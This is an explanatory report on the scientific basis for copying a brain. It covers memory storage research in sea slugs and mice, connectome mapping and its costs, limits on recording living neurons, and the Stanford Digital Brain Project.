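Copying a particular person would require copying their memories, which is possible only if memories are lasting physical changes that a scan could record. Neuroscientists call these changes engrams. In the 1960s they did not know what engrams were made of, or whether to look for them in individual cells. Kandel's *The molecular biology of memory* (2012) describes two schools of thought. One, associated with the psychologist Karl Lashley, held that memories lay in the electric field that many neurons produce together. The other followed the Spanish anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal and looked for them in the strength of synapses. In 1968 Kandel and Alden Spencer pointed out that no experiment could yet decide between the two. They wanted animals simple enough that researchers could trace a change in behaviour to particular cells.

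### Why Kandel chose a slug

Kandel settled on *Aplysia californica*, a purplish sea slug that grows up to a foot long and weighs up to six pounds, according to Scientific American's *Eric Kandel*. It has only about 20,000 neurons, and *Fear conditioning in invertebrates*, a review, adds that they are large, which makes them easy to record from. Researchers can also find the same neuron in one slug after another, which nobody can do with human brains.

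When something touches the slug's siphon, the spout through which it expels water, the slug pulls in its siphon and gill. Some of the sensory neurons that detect the touch connect directly to the motor neurons that move the gill, so that part of the pathway has only one synapse to study. Yet five forms of learning can change this reflex. In habituation, for example, the slug responds less and less to a repeated harmless touch. In sensitization, a shock to the tail makes it withdraw more strongly from a light touch elsewhere. Kandel's best known results concern sensitization, which is among the simplest forms of memory because the slug does not have to learn that one event predicts another.

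### From a shock to a stronger synapse

A tail shock excites neurons that release serotonin onto the sensory neurons. Inside a sensory neuron, the serotonin raises the level of cyclic AMP, a small molecule that carries signals within cells. Cyclic AMP activates an enzyme called protein kinase A, or PKA. In a resting cell, PKA's two regulatory parts block its two active parts. When cyclic AMP binds to the regulatory parts, they change shape and release the active parts, which attach phosphate groups to proteins at the ends of the axon. These include potassium channels and some of the proteins that help release transmitter, the chemical that crosses the synapse. At the next touch, the sensory neuron releases more transmitter and the motor neuron responds more strongly.

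Kandel and his colleagues tested this sequence by starting it partway through. In 1976 they injected cyclic AMP directly into sensory neurons, and transmitter release rose for a while without any shock. Four years later they injected the active part of PKA and got the same effect. The injections showed that these chemicals cause the increase, whereas measurements alone would have shown only that the chemicals rise when the slug learns.

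The same chemistry can record that one event came just before another. A touch to the siphon makes the sensory neuron fire, and calcium flows in. The calcium boosts the enzyme that makes cyclic AMP, so if the shock comes just after the touch, the serotonin has a larger effect. After enough such pairings, the slug responds more strongly to a touch at that spot than to a touch at a spot never paired with the shock.

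### How a brief memory becomes a lasting one

One shock sensitizes a slug for minutes, but repeated shocks with rests in between sensitize it for days or weeks. Researchers can reproduce this difference in a dish containing one sensory neuron and one motor neuron. One brief dose of serotonin strengthens the synapse between them for minutes, and several spaced doses can strengthen it for more than a week.

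The longer form depends on genes. Repeated doses of serotonin keep cyclic AMP high, and the active part of PKA recruits a second enzyme, MAP kinase. Both enzymes move into the cell's nucleus, where PKA activates CREB-1, a protein that switches on genes, and MAP kinase counteracts CREB-2, a protein that keeps them off. The first genes to respond produce proteins that switch on further genes, and these lead to the growth of new synapses. In 1990 Kandel's group blocked CREB-1 by injecting short pieces of DNA, which the protein bound to instead of the cell's own genes. This prevented the lasting change but left the brief one intact. When researchers later removed CREB-2, a single dose of serotonin, which normally strengthens the synapse for minutes, strengthened it for days, and new synapses grew.

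Craig Bailey and Mary Chen counted synapses in trained and untrained sea slugs. In slugs with long-term sensitization, the sensory neurons had more than twice as many transmitter-releasing terminals as in untrained slugs. In habituated slugs, these neurons made 35 percent fewer connections with other neurons than in untrained slugs. A good enough wiring map would therefore show the effects of training, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to preserve memories by scanning. But Bailey and Chen compared groups of slugs whose training they already knew. Inferring a single slug's training from its synapses would also require knowing how much the counts vary between untrained slugs.

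A neuron has many synapses but only one nucleus, so the products of its genes have to take effect at the right synapses. Experiments on slug neurons and rat brain tissue suggest that the products spread through the whole cell, but only synapses marked by recent activity make lasting use of them. When researchers injected activated CREB-1 into a sensory neuron, all its synapses grew stronger, but the effect faded within a day or two except at synapses marked by a pulse of serotonin. Kandel and Kausik Si have proposed that a protein called CPEB makes the change last. CPEB can switch into a form that converts other copies of the protein to the same form, as prions do, and in this form it keeps the synapse supplied with new proteins. Blocking CPEB in slugs disrupts a memory days after it has formed.

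### The RNA experiment

David Glanzman, a neurobiologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, has questioned whether the slug's memory is stored in its synapses. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2014), in *Reinstatement of long-term memory following erasure of its behavioral and synaptic expression*, trained pairs of slug neurons in a dish with serotonin, and the sensory neurons grew new swellings of the kind that form synapses. Treatments that erase memory in whole slugs then returned the number of swellings to its original level, but some new swellings survived and some old ones disappeared. In whole slugs, an apparently erased memory came back after training too brief to create one from scratch. Something had outlasted the synaptic growth, and Glanzman's group suspected chemical changes to the DNA in the nucleus.

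Bédécarrats, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *RNA from Trained Aplysia Can Induce an Epigenetic Engram for Long-Term Sensitization*, then tried to move a memory from one slug to another by injecting RNA. Cells copy RNA from their DNA, and some kinds of RNA affect which genes are active. The researchers gave donor slugs five rounds of tail shocks on each of two days. They tested the donors' reflexes a day later, removed the main clusters of neurons and extracted all their RNA. Each untrained recipient received 70 micrograms of RNA, pooled from several donors. A day after the injection, an experimenter who did not know which RNA a slug had received touched its siphon and timed how long the siphon stayed withdrawn.

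| Slugs | Number | Average withdrawal (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained donors | 31 | 1.2 |
| Trained donors | 34 | 56.4 |
| Recipients of RNA from untrained donors | 7 | 5.4 |
| Recipients of RNA from trained donors | 7 | 38.0 |
| Recipients of RNA from trained donors, plus a drug that blocks DNA methylation | 7 | 1.4 |
| Recipients of RNA from trained donors, plus the drug's solvent alone | 3 | 35.7 |

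In DNA methylation, small chemical tags attach to DNA and can reduce the activity of genes for a long time. Ordinary sensitization in slugs also depends on methylation, so the drug's effect suggests that the injected RNA acted through a similar mechanism.

The effects on single cells were weaker. Sensory neurons in a dish fired about 57 percent more spikes after a day in RNA from trained slugs, and fewer after a day in RNA from untrained ones. Motor neurons' excitability did not change, and it does not increase in ordinary sensitization either. Average synaptic strength did not differ significantly between the treatments, but five of the 32 synapses exposed to trained slugs' RNA grew stronger by more than 150 percent, and none of the 57 comparison synapses did.

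The groups were small, and one control group had only three slugs. In the 1960s, several laboratories had also reported transferring memories, between flatworms by cannibalism and between rats by injecting RNA, but many others failed to repeat the results. Critics suspected that the recipients were responding to traces of the donors' stress or arousal. Sensitization is especially open to this criticism because a sensitized slug is just more reactive. RNA that made sensory neurons more excitable could produce the same behaviour without containing a record of anything. *An Emerging Role for RNA in a Memory-Like Behavioral Effect in Aplysia* (Carney, 2018), the journal's own summary of the study, was suitably careful. No independent replication has become well known, so the evidence still comes mainly from Glanzman's laboratory.

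In *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (2019), Abraham, Jones and Glanzman called the RNA result difficult, and perhaps impossible, to reconcile with storage at synapses. That seems too strong. RNA could cause changes in synapses and cell membranes, just as a tail shock does, without storing the memory itself. They also described the main difficulty for their own view. Learning can strengthen some of a neuron's synapses and leave thousands of others unchanged, and it is hard to see how a record in the nucleus could specify which ones to strengthen. They suggested that neurons might identify their partners by exchanging RNA in tiny packages, but they acknowledged that this is speculative.

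### What memory outside the synapses would mean for a copy

If part of a memory lies outside the synapses, a map of the wiring would be incomplete, but how much that matters depends on what is missing. The mildest case is a change in a whole neuron's excitability, for which a copy would need perhaps one extra value per neuron, on top of the more than a thousand synapses per neuron it must already include. But an ordinary electron microscope image shows a cell's shape and reveals little about how easily it fires. *A positive feedback loop between sensory and octopaminergic neurons underlies nociceptive plasticity*, a recent study of fruit fly larvae, gives an example. Pain-sensing neurons that were repeatedly stimulated during development responded two to three times as strongly as those in other larvae, but the shape of their dendrites did not change.

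Replicating a brain would be harder if the content of memories were stored in DNA methylation. The human genome has about 28 million sites where the usual kind of methylation tag can attach. At one bit per site, a full record for 86 billion neurons would take about 300,000 trillion bytes, more than 600 times the size of the uncompressed list of synapses worked out earlier. Collecting the data would be harder than storing it, because researchers would have to read the tags in every neuron while keeping track of that neuron's place in the wiring. No existing method can do this for a whole brain.

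Experiments on mammals provide some evidence that single cells store part of what an animal learns. Abraham and colleagues describe experiments in which Purkinje cells, large neurons in the cerebellum, learned the interval between two signals and timed a pause in their firing to match it. The timing did not seem to come from the surrounding network, so it probably came from mechanisms inside the cells.

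These possibilities make a scan more demanding but not hopeless. McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Structural brain preservation*, argue that the connectome must be preserved together with the important molecules at each point. They expect many of these molecules to vary together, so measuring some could help estimate others. They also point to operations in which surgeons cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops. The patients wake with their long-term memories and personalities largely intact, so those memories cannot depend on continuous firing, which a scan of a preserved brain could not capture.

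### Tagging and reactivating memories in mice

Much of the slug's chemistry also occurs in other animals. Fruit flies with mutations in the cyclic AMP pathway have poor short-term memory, and *Skewing information flow through pre- and postsynaptic plasticity in the mushroom bodies* describes the role of cyclic AMP and PKA in the part of the fly's brain used to learn about smells. In mammals, researchers study long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in synaptic strength after a burst of rapid stimulation. In the hippocampus, a region needed for remembering events and places, one burst produces an early phase of strengthening that lasts one to three hours. Four or more bursts produce a late phase that lasts at least a day and, as in the slug, requires PKA and new proteins. In mice with impaired PKA or CREB-1, the early phase was normal but the late phase failed, and the mice had poor long-term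 memory for places.

The match is only partial. In the slug's reflex, short-term sensitization makes the sensory neuron release more transmitter. At one much-studied set of synapses in the hippocampus, the main change is that the receiving neuron adds receptors. Kandel also says CREB has a more complicated role in memories for facts and events than in reflexes.

In 2012 Susumu Tonegawa's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reactivated a memory in mice by stimulating cells that had been active when it formed. They engineered the mice so that active neurons would be tagged with a light-sensitive protein, but only when an antibiotic was removed from the animals' food. The researchers removed the antibiotic and gave the mice shocks in one box, which tagged some of the neurons active in the hippocampus at the time. Later, in a different box where nothing bad had happened, they shone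 light on the tagged cells through an optical fibre, and the mice froze in fear. Light did not have this effect in mice whose cells had been tagged during a harmless experience.

A year later the group created a false memory. They tagged cells while mice explored a safe box, then reactivated those cells while shocking the mice somewhere else. Afterwards, the mice feared the safe box. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) lists later experiments in which researchers selectively erased memories and artificially linked them.

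Tonegawa's group also produced evidence that could support Glanzman's view. In 2015 they trained mice to fear a box and then gave them a drug that blocks the making of new proteins. The mice no longer froze in the box, and the synaptic strengthening the researchers had measured was gone. Yet shining light on the tagged cells still made the mice freeze. The memory may have survived inside the cells. Tonegawa's group proposed instead that it is stored in the pattern of connections between cells, and that the strength of those connections determines how easily the mouse can recall it. Another possibility is that the drug spared strengthening at synapses nobody measured.

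Other experiments give more direct evidence that memories are stored in synapses. In the amygdala, a region involved in fear, researchers have weakened the synapses that carried a learned association and made the memory disappear, then strengthened them and brought it back. When two fear memories shared many neurons, changing the synapses for one left the other intact. This is hard to explain if memories are stored only in cell bodies, since the two memories had some of those in common.

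In 2025 Marco Uytiepo, Anton Maximov and colleagues published electron microscope reconstructions of tagged neurons in the mouse hippocampus about a week after learning. The tagged neurons had more of an unusual kind of terminal that contacts several receiving sites at once, but they did not connect preferentially with one another. Searching a wiring map for a tightly linked cluster of cells might therefore fail to locate a memory. *Learning reorganizes dendritic and stabilizes axon initial segment inhibitory synapses in CA1* reports on synapses that quiet neurons. Over two weeks of imaging in mice, fear learning rearranged these synapses on the dendrites and stabilised those near the start of the axon, where spikes begin, so a map limited to excitatory synapses would leave out part of the change.

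Experimenters can switch on one of these memories without being able to read it. Tonegawa's group knew the tagged cells had to do with a shock because they had given the shock. They could not have worked out what an unfamiliar mouse feared by looking at its cells. The results are still helpful for emulation, because they show that activating the right physical parts can produce remembering even when the experimenter does not understand how those parts represent the event.

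### KIBRA and PKMzeta

Memories can last for decades, but the molecules in synapses do not. Abraham and colleagues report that half the molecules of most synaptic proteins are replaced within two to five days. In one part of the mouse hippocampus, the small spines on which many synapses sit last only a week or two on average. So brains need a way to keep a connection strong while replacing its parts.

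One candidate for the molecule that maintains memories is PKMzeta, an enzyme that stays active after learning and helps to keep extra receptors in the synapse. In 2006 Todd Sacktor, André Fenton and colleagues reported that a drug designed to block PKMzeta erased an established spatial memory in rats. In 2013 two other groups cast doubt on the enzyme's role by breeding mice without it. The mice could still form lasting memories, and the drug still disrupted those memories, so it must act on something besides PKMzeta.

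In 2024 Sacktor, Fenton and colleagues reported in *Science Advances* that PKMzeta attaches to KIBRA, a protein at the synapse whose gene is linked to differences in human memory. Two compounds that keep the proteins apart reversed long-lasting potentiation in brain tissue and disrupted established spatial memories in mice, including memories a month old. Neither compound measurably affected ordinary transmission between neurons. Mice born without PKMzeta kept their memories when given the compounds, apparently because related enzymes had taken over its function. According to the researchers, KIBRA keeps PKMzeta at the synapses that learning strengthened, and the pairing persists as new copies of each protein replace old ones.

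Glanzman's group had already found that blocking a slug relative of PKMzeta abolishes long-term sensitization, so this mechanism too may be partly shared. If the 2024 result holds up, a scan that showed where KIBRA and PKMzeta were joined might reveal which synapses a brain was keeping strong, but it would not show what those synapses helped the animal remember. A copy that ran for only a few minutes could probably treat synaptic strengths as fixed, but one meant to learn for years would need rules for how those strengths last and change.

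### How much slug research can support

Slug research is little help in reading a human memory. It shows in detail how a connection between neurons changes, but not what a pattern of billions of connections represents. A human brain has over four million times as many neurons as the slug, and remembering a childhood holiday is a different kind of task from pulling in a gill. Kandel wrote in 2012 that strengthening a synapse is not enough to store a complex memory, because the change has to alter the flow of information through a whole group of neurons. He said that research on how people recall memories was only just beginning.

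However, the same research supports the idea that memories are stored as lasting physical changes in the brain, which emulation requires. Kandel and his colleagues traced one kind of memory to lasting changes in particular cells, and other researchers found related mechanisms in flies and mice. If memories instead lay in a passing electrical field, as Lashley's school suspected, scanning a preserved brain would be pointless. The RNA experiment is consistent with physical storage, since RNA and methylated DNA are physical too, but it affects how much a scan would have to capture.

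None of this research gives a date for replicating the human brain, so the claim that sea slugs cannot justify a mid-century forecast is correct. But it does not refute anyone's forecast, because no leading forecaster, including Kurzweil, is known to have based one on slug research. The claim is more useful as a warning about how long it can take to turn knowledge of a mechanism into an application. Scientific American's *Unraveling the brain's secrets* describes a Society for Neuroscience meeting where Kandel lamented how little progress researchers had made on new kinds of drugs for conditions such as depression, decades after his first results in slugs.

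### A prize for decoding a memory

A more direct test would be to give somebody a map of an animal's brain and ask what the animal had learned. Aspirational Neuroscience, a group run by the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth, offers $100,000 for doing this. According to *The Brain Preservation Foundation*, an article about the group's sister organisation, the prize will go to the first team to work out what a "non-trivial" memory contains using only a fixed map of synapses.

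The prize's difficulty depends heavily on what counts as "non-trivial". Telling a sensitized slug from an untrained one by counting its terminals would be impressive, but it would reveal little more than whether the slug was easily startled. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues give the route through a maze and a remembered password as examples of non-trivial memories. To find either in a wiring map, researchers would have to understand the neural code well enough to know how that brain represents places or symbols. In this respect the prize is harder than emulation, because the builders of an emulation could in principle run a memory without decoding it.

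In July 2025 the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation, co-hosted a discussion of papers to nominate for that year's Memory Decoding Prize, with awards to follow at a Society for Neuroscience event in November. The $100,000 was still on offer when the Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 227 Decoding Memories* presented a panel discussion from that event. The panellists, who included brain-mapping specialists from Google Research and the Allen Institute, discussed what should count as a memory and the slow work of proofreading, in which people check and correct the connections that software has traced. Researchers have had few suitable wiring maps of animals with a known history of learning, so the lack of a winner does not show that such maps contain no readable memories.

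The organisers did not originally expect quick success. In its plan for a series of $25,000 prizes, the Brain Preservation Foundation (2019) compared a preserved human brain to a time capsule that only 22nd-century neuroscience and technology could open.

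## Measurements of brain wiring and brain activity

To build an emulation from a scan, engineers would need a map of the brain's wiring and enough recordings of living neurons to know how they behave. Researchers make wiring maps from dead tissue, so they can take as long as they like. But they have to record activity in living animals, which limits how much of a brain they can observe and how fast.

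### How researchers map a brain

Nearly all existing connectomes were made using electron microscopes. The thinnest branches of neurons are less than 100 nanometres across (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and an ordinary light microscope blurs anything smaller than about 250 nanometres.

Researchers first preserve the brain's structure with chemicals, stain it so that cell membranes show up, and harden it in resin. Then they cut it into slices, often just tens of nanometres thick, and photograph every slice. Software lines up the images, follows each neuron from one slice to the next and marks the synapses. People then proofread the result. The software's two main kinds of mistake are breaking one neuron into pieces and joining two neurons into one. A wrong join is especially harmful because it can give a neuron thousands of false connections.

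The main rival method enlarges the tissue instead of using a more powerful microscope. In expansion microscopy, which Ed Boyden's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology introduced in 2015, researchers form a gel throughout the tissue, anchor the molecules of interest to it, and add water. The gel swells and moves the molecules apart evenly. If it expands to 16 times its original length in each direction, a light microscope that can separate points 300 nanometres apart can separate points that were originally about 19 nanometres apart. Zanichelli and colleagues report that such methods have reached a resolution of about 20 nanometres, fine enough to trace all the neurons in a sample of mouse cortex.

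Another advantage of expansion microscopy, which may matter more for emulation, is that researchers can attach coloured labels to particular proteins in the tissue. By contrast, electron microscopes reveal little about which molecules a cell contains. Researchers can also give each neuron its own combination of proteins as a barcode, so that software can match up separated pieces of the same cell. So far these have been achieved separately. Several groups have imaged entire mouse brains far faster than an electron microscope could, but not finely enough to trace every connection. A third method, X-ray microscopy, works on much thicker slices, but has resolved single synapses only under specialised laboratory conditions.

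### From a worm to a cubic millimetre of human brain

John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published the first connectome, of the roundworm *C. elegans*, in 1986, after 15 years of work. It covered 302 neurons, with about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, where two cells connect electrically. The team's computer, which had 64 kilobytes of memory, was inadequate, so they traced the neurons in coloured pen on printed images. The map is a composite of parts of five worms: three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and a male.

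Later researchers mapped individual worms, and about ten such datasets now exist. In these datasets, up to 40 or 50 percent of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, although the neurons that touch each other are mostly the same. This variation could matter a lot for copying one individual, but nobody yet knows how much of it affects behaviour.

| Animal | Published | Neurons | Extent of the map |
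|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 1986 | 302 | Whole nervous system, traced by hand |
| Zebrafish larva | 2022 | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged and traced by software; proofreading unfinished in autumn 2025 |
| Fruit fly, adult female | 2024 | 139,255 | Whole brain, proofread |
| Human | 2024 | About 16,000 | 1 cubic millimetre of cortex; 104 neurons fully proofread |
| Mouse | 2025 | About 120,000 | 1 cubic millimetre of cortex; a small fraction of neurons proofread |
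| Fruit fly, adult male | 2026 | 166,700 | Brain and nerve cord, proofread |

The female fly map comes from FlyWire, a consortium of scientists and trained proofreaders who began correcting the software's tracing in 2019. Another team had published the images in 2018, six years before the map was finished. The map includes more than 50 million synapses and, for most neurons, the main transmitter the cell releases, which software infers from the images.

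A fly's brain controls its legs and wings through a nerve cord, roughly equivalent to a spinal cord. Researchers had mapped the brain and the cord in separate animals, so nobody could follow a signal from a fly's eye to its leg. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) describes the first map to include both, joined through an intact neck. The map was the largest connectome of a whole brain when it appeared in September 2026. The researchers compared it with the female brain and found that just under 5 percent of the male's brain neurons were unique to males or different in form. Because those neurons connect to many others, 12 percent of the male's neurons were wired differently.

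No one has mapped a whole mammalian brain in this detail. Software detected 523 million synapses in the mouse sample, which comes from the visual cortex. The sample is unusually valuable because the team filmed the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos, before slicing the tissue. In autumn 2025 the next target was 10 cubic millimetres, or a little over 2 percent of a mouse brain.

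The human sample is a piece of temporal cortex that surgeons removed while operating on a woman with epilepsy. Based on the volumes given earlier, it is 0.00007 to 0.0001 percent of a human brain, or about one part in a million. Zanichelli and colleagues give the share as 0.00007 percent in one place and 0.000001 percent in another, and the smaller figure appears to be a mistake. The 104 fully proofread neurons are about one in every 830 million neurons in a human brain.

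### What a map costs

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the worm's connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, from preparing the tissue to proofreading. Recent work on larval zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron. At that price a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion.

Even those totals are probably too low, because mammalian neurons are bigger and more complicated. A mouse has about 8 times as much brain volume per neuron as a zebrafish larva, and a human has 15 to 22 times as much. If the cost rose in proportion to volume, a human connectome would cost more than $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual economic output. Mapping a human brain by mid-century therefore depends on prices continuing to fall a long way.

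Proofreading accounts for much of the expense. The male fly's map took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, or about half an hour per neuron, assuming a 2,000-hour working year. At the same rate, a mouse would take about 18,000 years of labour and a human about 23 million. The latest tracing software makes far fewer errors, so mapping a mouse would probably take less labour than this rate implies.

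Storage is an easier problem. If researchers record an image point every 10 nanometres in each direction, a cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ points. At two bytes per point, that is 2 petabytes, or 2 million gigabytes. A whole mouse brain would need about 1 exabyte, which is 1,000 petabytes. For a human brain, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, or 2,000 to 2,800 exabytes. Recent methods compress such images by a factor of up to 128, which could reduce the human total to between 16 and 22 exabytes.

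The wiring itself takes up far less space. The list of synaptic targets calculated earlier is 450 trillion bytes uncompressed, less than a millionth the size of the uncompressed images. Researchers could in principle delete the images after tracing the wiring, but then they could not correct mistakes or recover details that turned out to matter.

### Recording living neurons

Electrodes are the most precise way to record spikes. Researchers push a thin silicon probe into the brain, and contacts along its length pick up the voltage changes when nearby neurons fire. The timing is accurate to about a thousandth of a second. But a probe detects only neurons close to its path, so even experiments with several probes record from a few thousand cells at most.

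Calcium imaging covers many more neurons. Researchers genetically engineer an animal so that its neurons make a protein that glows more brightly when calcium enters the cell, as it does after a spike. They then film the glow through a microscope. The glow lasts much longer than a spike, so spikes in quick succession blur together. The microscope also has to scan the brain layer by layer, so it takes longer to return to the same neuron when it covers more tissue.

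Voltage imaging may eventually combine wide coverage with precise timing. It relies on proteins whose brightness follows the cell's voltage directly, so it can capture single spikes. Because spikes are brief, the camera must take hundreds of pictures a second, and each one collects very little light. Shining more light on the cells damages them and makes the proteins fade. Recordings of larval zebrafish have approached tens of thousands of neurons at speeds fast enough to capture spikes, but only for short periods.

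| Recording | Neurons | Share of the animal's neurons | Measurements of each neuron per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, calcium imaging | About 150 | Half | 1.7 |
| Zebrafish larva, calcium imaging of nearly the whole brain | About 80,000 | 80 to 90% | 1 |
| Zebrafish larva, faster calcium imaging of a small region | About 6,000 | 6% | 26 |
| Mouse cortex, calcium imaging | About 1 million | 1.4% | About 2 |
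| Mouse, electrodes | A few thousand | Less than 0.01% | Thousands |

The zebrafish larva is the most favourable animal for whole-brain recording, because it is transparent and can breathe through its skin while researchers hold its head still in a gel. Zanichelli and colleagues count a recording as whole-brain if it captures more than 90 percent of an animal's neurons at once, which nobody has yet done in any animal. To compare methods, they multiply the number of neurons recorded by the number of times each is measured per second, up to a maximum of 200. By that standard, a complete recording of the larva would produce 20 million measurements a second. The near-complete film in the table produces 80,000, or 0.4 percent of that.

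Fly brains are smaller than zebrafish brains but harder to image, because the air-filled tubes that carry oxygen through them scatter and distort light. In 2025 a group surgically removed the tubes and imaged the whole brain 28 times a second. But each point in their images covered a depth of about 10 micrometres, and the cell bodies of most neurons in the central brain are only 2 to 6 micrometres wide, so the images did not separate individual neurons.

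Short sessions are another limitation. In the worm study in the table, researchers filmed each animal for 16 minutes, less than a thousandth of its two-week life. Across all species, a lifetime is at least 100 to 1,000 times as long as the longest recording. An animal in a brief session, often with its head fixed, performs only a few of its behaviours, so researchers learn little from the recording about how its brain controls the rest.

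### Why whole mammalian brains may stay out of reach

Brain tissue scatters light, so better cameras alone will not extend these recordings to a whole mouse brain. Two-photon microscopes use infrared light to penetrate further, but they reach only 0.6 to 0.8 millimetres into a mouse brain, which is several millimetres deep. The human cortex alone is 2 to 4 millimetres thick. Researchers can implant a small lens to see deeper, but the lens damages or displaces the tissue above the area being imaged.

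Electrodes do not have this problem with depth, but they take up room. If one probe could record 1,000 neurons, recording all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain would take 70,000 probes, which would damage the brain too much for the recording to be useful. Lasers and electronics also give off heat, and a brain can tolerate only a little warming. In 2013 Adam Marblestone and colleagues analyzed the physics of recording every neuron in a mouse brain at millisecond precision and found that every existing method fell short by orders of magnitude.

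Researchers face stricter limits in people. They cannot engineer a volunteer's neurons to glow, as they can with a mouse, and they place electrodes inside the brain only for medical reasons. Zanichelli and colleagues expect comprehensive recordings of whole mammalian brains to stay extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They see mammalian wiring maps as hard too, but not limited in the same fundamental way. Wiring maps use fixed tissue, which does not move or overheat, and many microscopes can work on different slices at once.

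These limits do not rule out an emulation, because Sandberg and Bostrom's method does not require recording the activity of every neuron in the brain being copied. But researchers need some recordings to work out the rules that govern neurons' behavior and to check that a model is right. In the short summary of their work, Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that emulations of larger brains will probably have to extrapolate from partial recordings. Engineers might then have a complete wiring map of a person's brain but be unable to confirm that most of the neurons in their model were behaving correctly.

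### Signals that the worm's wiring does not explain

A connectome would be much more useful if researchers could use it to work out how signals travel. The worm is the best animal in which to test this, because its wiring has been public since 1986 and it has few enough neurons to stimulate one by one. Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues at Princeton University tested this in a study published in *Nature* in 2023.

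They engineered worms whose neurons fired in response to one colour of light and glowed under another when calcium rose. A colour-coding system let them identify each neuron by name. They then activated one neuron at a time and filmed the others in the worm's head. By repeating this across many animals, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. For each pair, they measured whether activating the first neuron changed the activity of the second, and how strongly and quickly.

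The results often differed from what the group expected from the anatomy. To find out why, they repeated the experiment in mutant worms whose neurons have trouble releasing neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can drift between cells without a synapse. Some signals disappeared in the mutants. Several of those signals had arrived in less than a second, although neuroscientists usually think of neuropeptides as slow, and many had passed between neurons with no direct connection. The measured signals also predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than models based on anatomy did.

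This is strong evidence that a map of synapses is not enough to predict activity, at least in worms. Part of the mismatch could come from the group's assumptions about the strength of each synapse, which the map doesn't record, but the mutants show that signals were also travelling outside the wiring. How far the result applies to people is less clear. Many worm neurons respond in a graded way instead of firing spikes, and worms rely unusually heavily on signals outside their synapses. Their genome encodes more than 300 neuropeptides, and by 2023 researchers had found 461 pairings between these and their receptors.

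The result means that scans would have to capture more than wiring to replicate a brain. Neuropeptides act through receptors, which are proteins, so a scan could in principle show which cells release a peptide and which can detect it. Modellers would then need rules for how far each peptide spreads and how it affects the cells it reaches.

### What else the maps leave out

Standard electron microscope maps leave out more than neuropeptides. They show that a synapse exists and how big it is, but its size is only a rough guide to its strength. They don't show the receptors on the receiving side, which matter because the same transmitter can excite one cell and quiet another. They also don't show which ion channels, the tiny pores that control a neuron's voltage, each cell has or where they are, so modellers have to guess how readily the cell fires. Even the worm maps often miss gap junctions.

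Neuromodulators such as dopamine and serotonin are difficult to add to a wiring map because they change from moment to moment, and a static map cannot show which chemicals were present when the animal was hungry, asleep or afraid. In flies, researchers can use proteins that light up in the presence of dopamine, serotonin or acetylcholine, but they have few tools for observing neuropeptides, for which flies have about 50 genes.

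The rules by which synapses change are another gap. Mapping destroys the brain, so nobody can map the same brain before and after it learns something. Researchers have to compare different animals, whose wiring would differ even without learning, or watch small numbers of synapses in living animals.

Zanichelli and colleagues propose collecting data on the wiring, molecules and activity of the same individual worms, fish and flies to learn how structure determines function and which of these details an emulation needs. Modellers could then apply the findings to mammals, whose structure researchers can map but whose activity they can only sample. This is a sensible way round the physical limits, and the mouse sample with its 75,000 filmed neurons is a start. But inferring a neuron's behaviour from its structure is still an unsolved problem, and a solution for flies might not carry over to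 the human cortex. The plan also depends on very few people, since Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

### The Stanford Digital Brain Project

Some researchers are trying to model the human brain without measuring single neurons. Stanford University's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute launched the Stanford Digital Brain Project on 2 November 2026. The researchers plan to scan roughly 100 people for a total of about 14,000 hours over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). That averages about 140 hours per person. Private donors are funding the project, and Stanford has not disclosed the amount. The team will use the scans to train a foundation model, a large neural network that learns general patterns from large amounts of data, much as language models learn from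 text.

The project combines two kinds of scanner. A powerful functional MRI machine measures blood oxygen at a scale of millimetres, but blood responds seconds later than neurons do. A wearable helmet detects the magnetic fields of active neurons to within a thousandth of a second but cannot locate the neurons precisely. Seda Akibiyik, a researcher on the project, said in *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (Chan, 2026), "If you use only one, you're losing out on important aspects." The team was then still waiting for ethical approval to recruit participants.

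The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) lists ten planned rounds of experiments, each adding another area of mental life. In the first, people will watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make judgements from memory and describe what they experienced. They will do this in one scanner and then the other, so the model has to combine recordings from different moments. The researchers will test the model on conditions left out of its training and on data from other laboratories. They hope eventually to predict how a brain will respond to a disease or a treatment.

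Stanford's researchers also hypothesise that a model trained to match both kinds of scan, together with behaviour, could rival recordings from inside the brain. This is ambitious because functional MRI measures the combined effect of thousands of neurons on the blood supply. A cubic millimetre of the human cortex sample contained about 16,000 neurons, and an enormous number of spike patterns would produce the same measurement. The magnetic recordings and the behaviour would rule out some of these patterns, but the model would have to choose among the rest using patterns it had learned. Researchers could check its predictions against electrode recordings from epilepsy patients, though only in the few places where surgeons had put electrodes.

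In its report on the launch, The Transmitter said it was unclear whether the project is feasible and how useful it would be to science. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) describes another model of this type as a digital twin of human neural activity that predicts the brain's response to almost any sight or sound. *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (Mesa, 2026) reports that neuroscientists disagree about whether such models will help them understand the brain. Thomas Serre, who studies vision at Brown University, told The Brown Daily Herald (2026) that such models can predict brain responses very accurately without using the same mechanisms as the brain.

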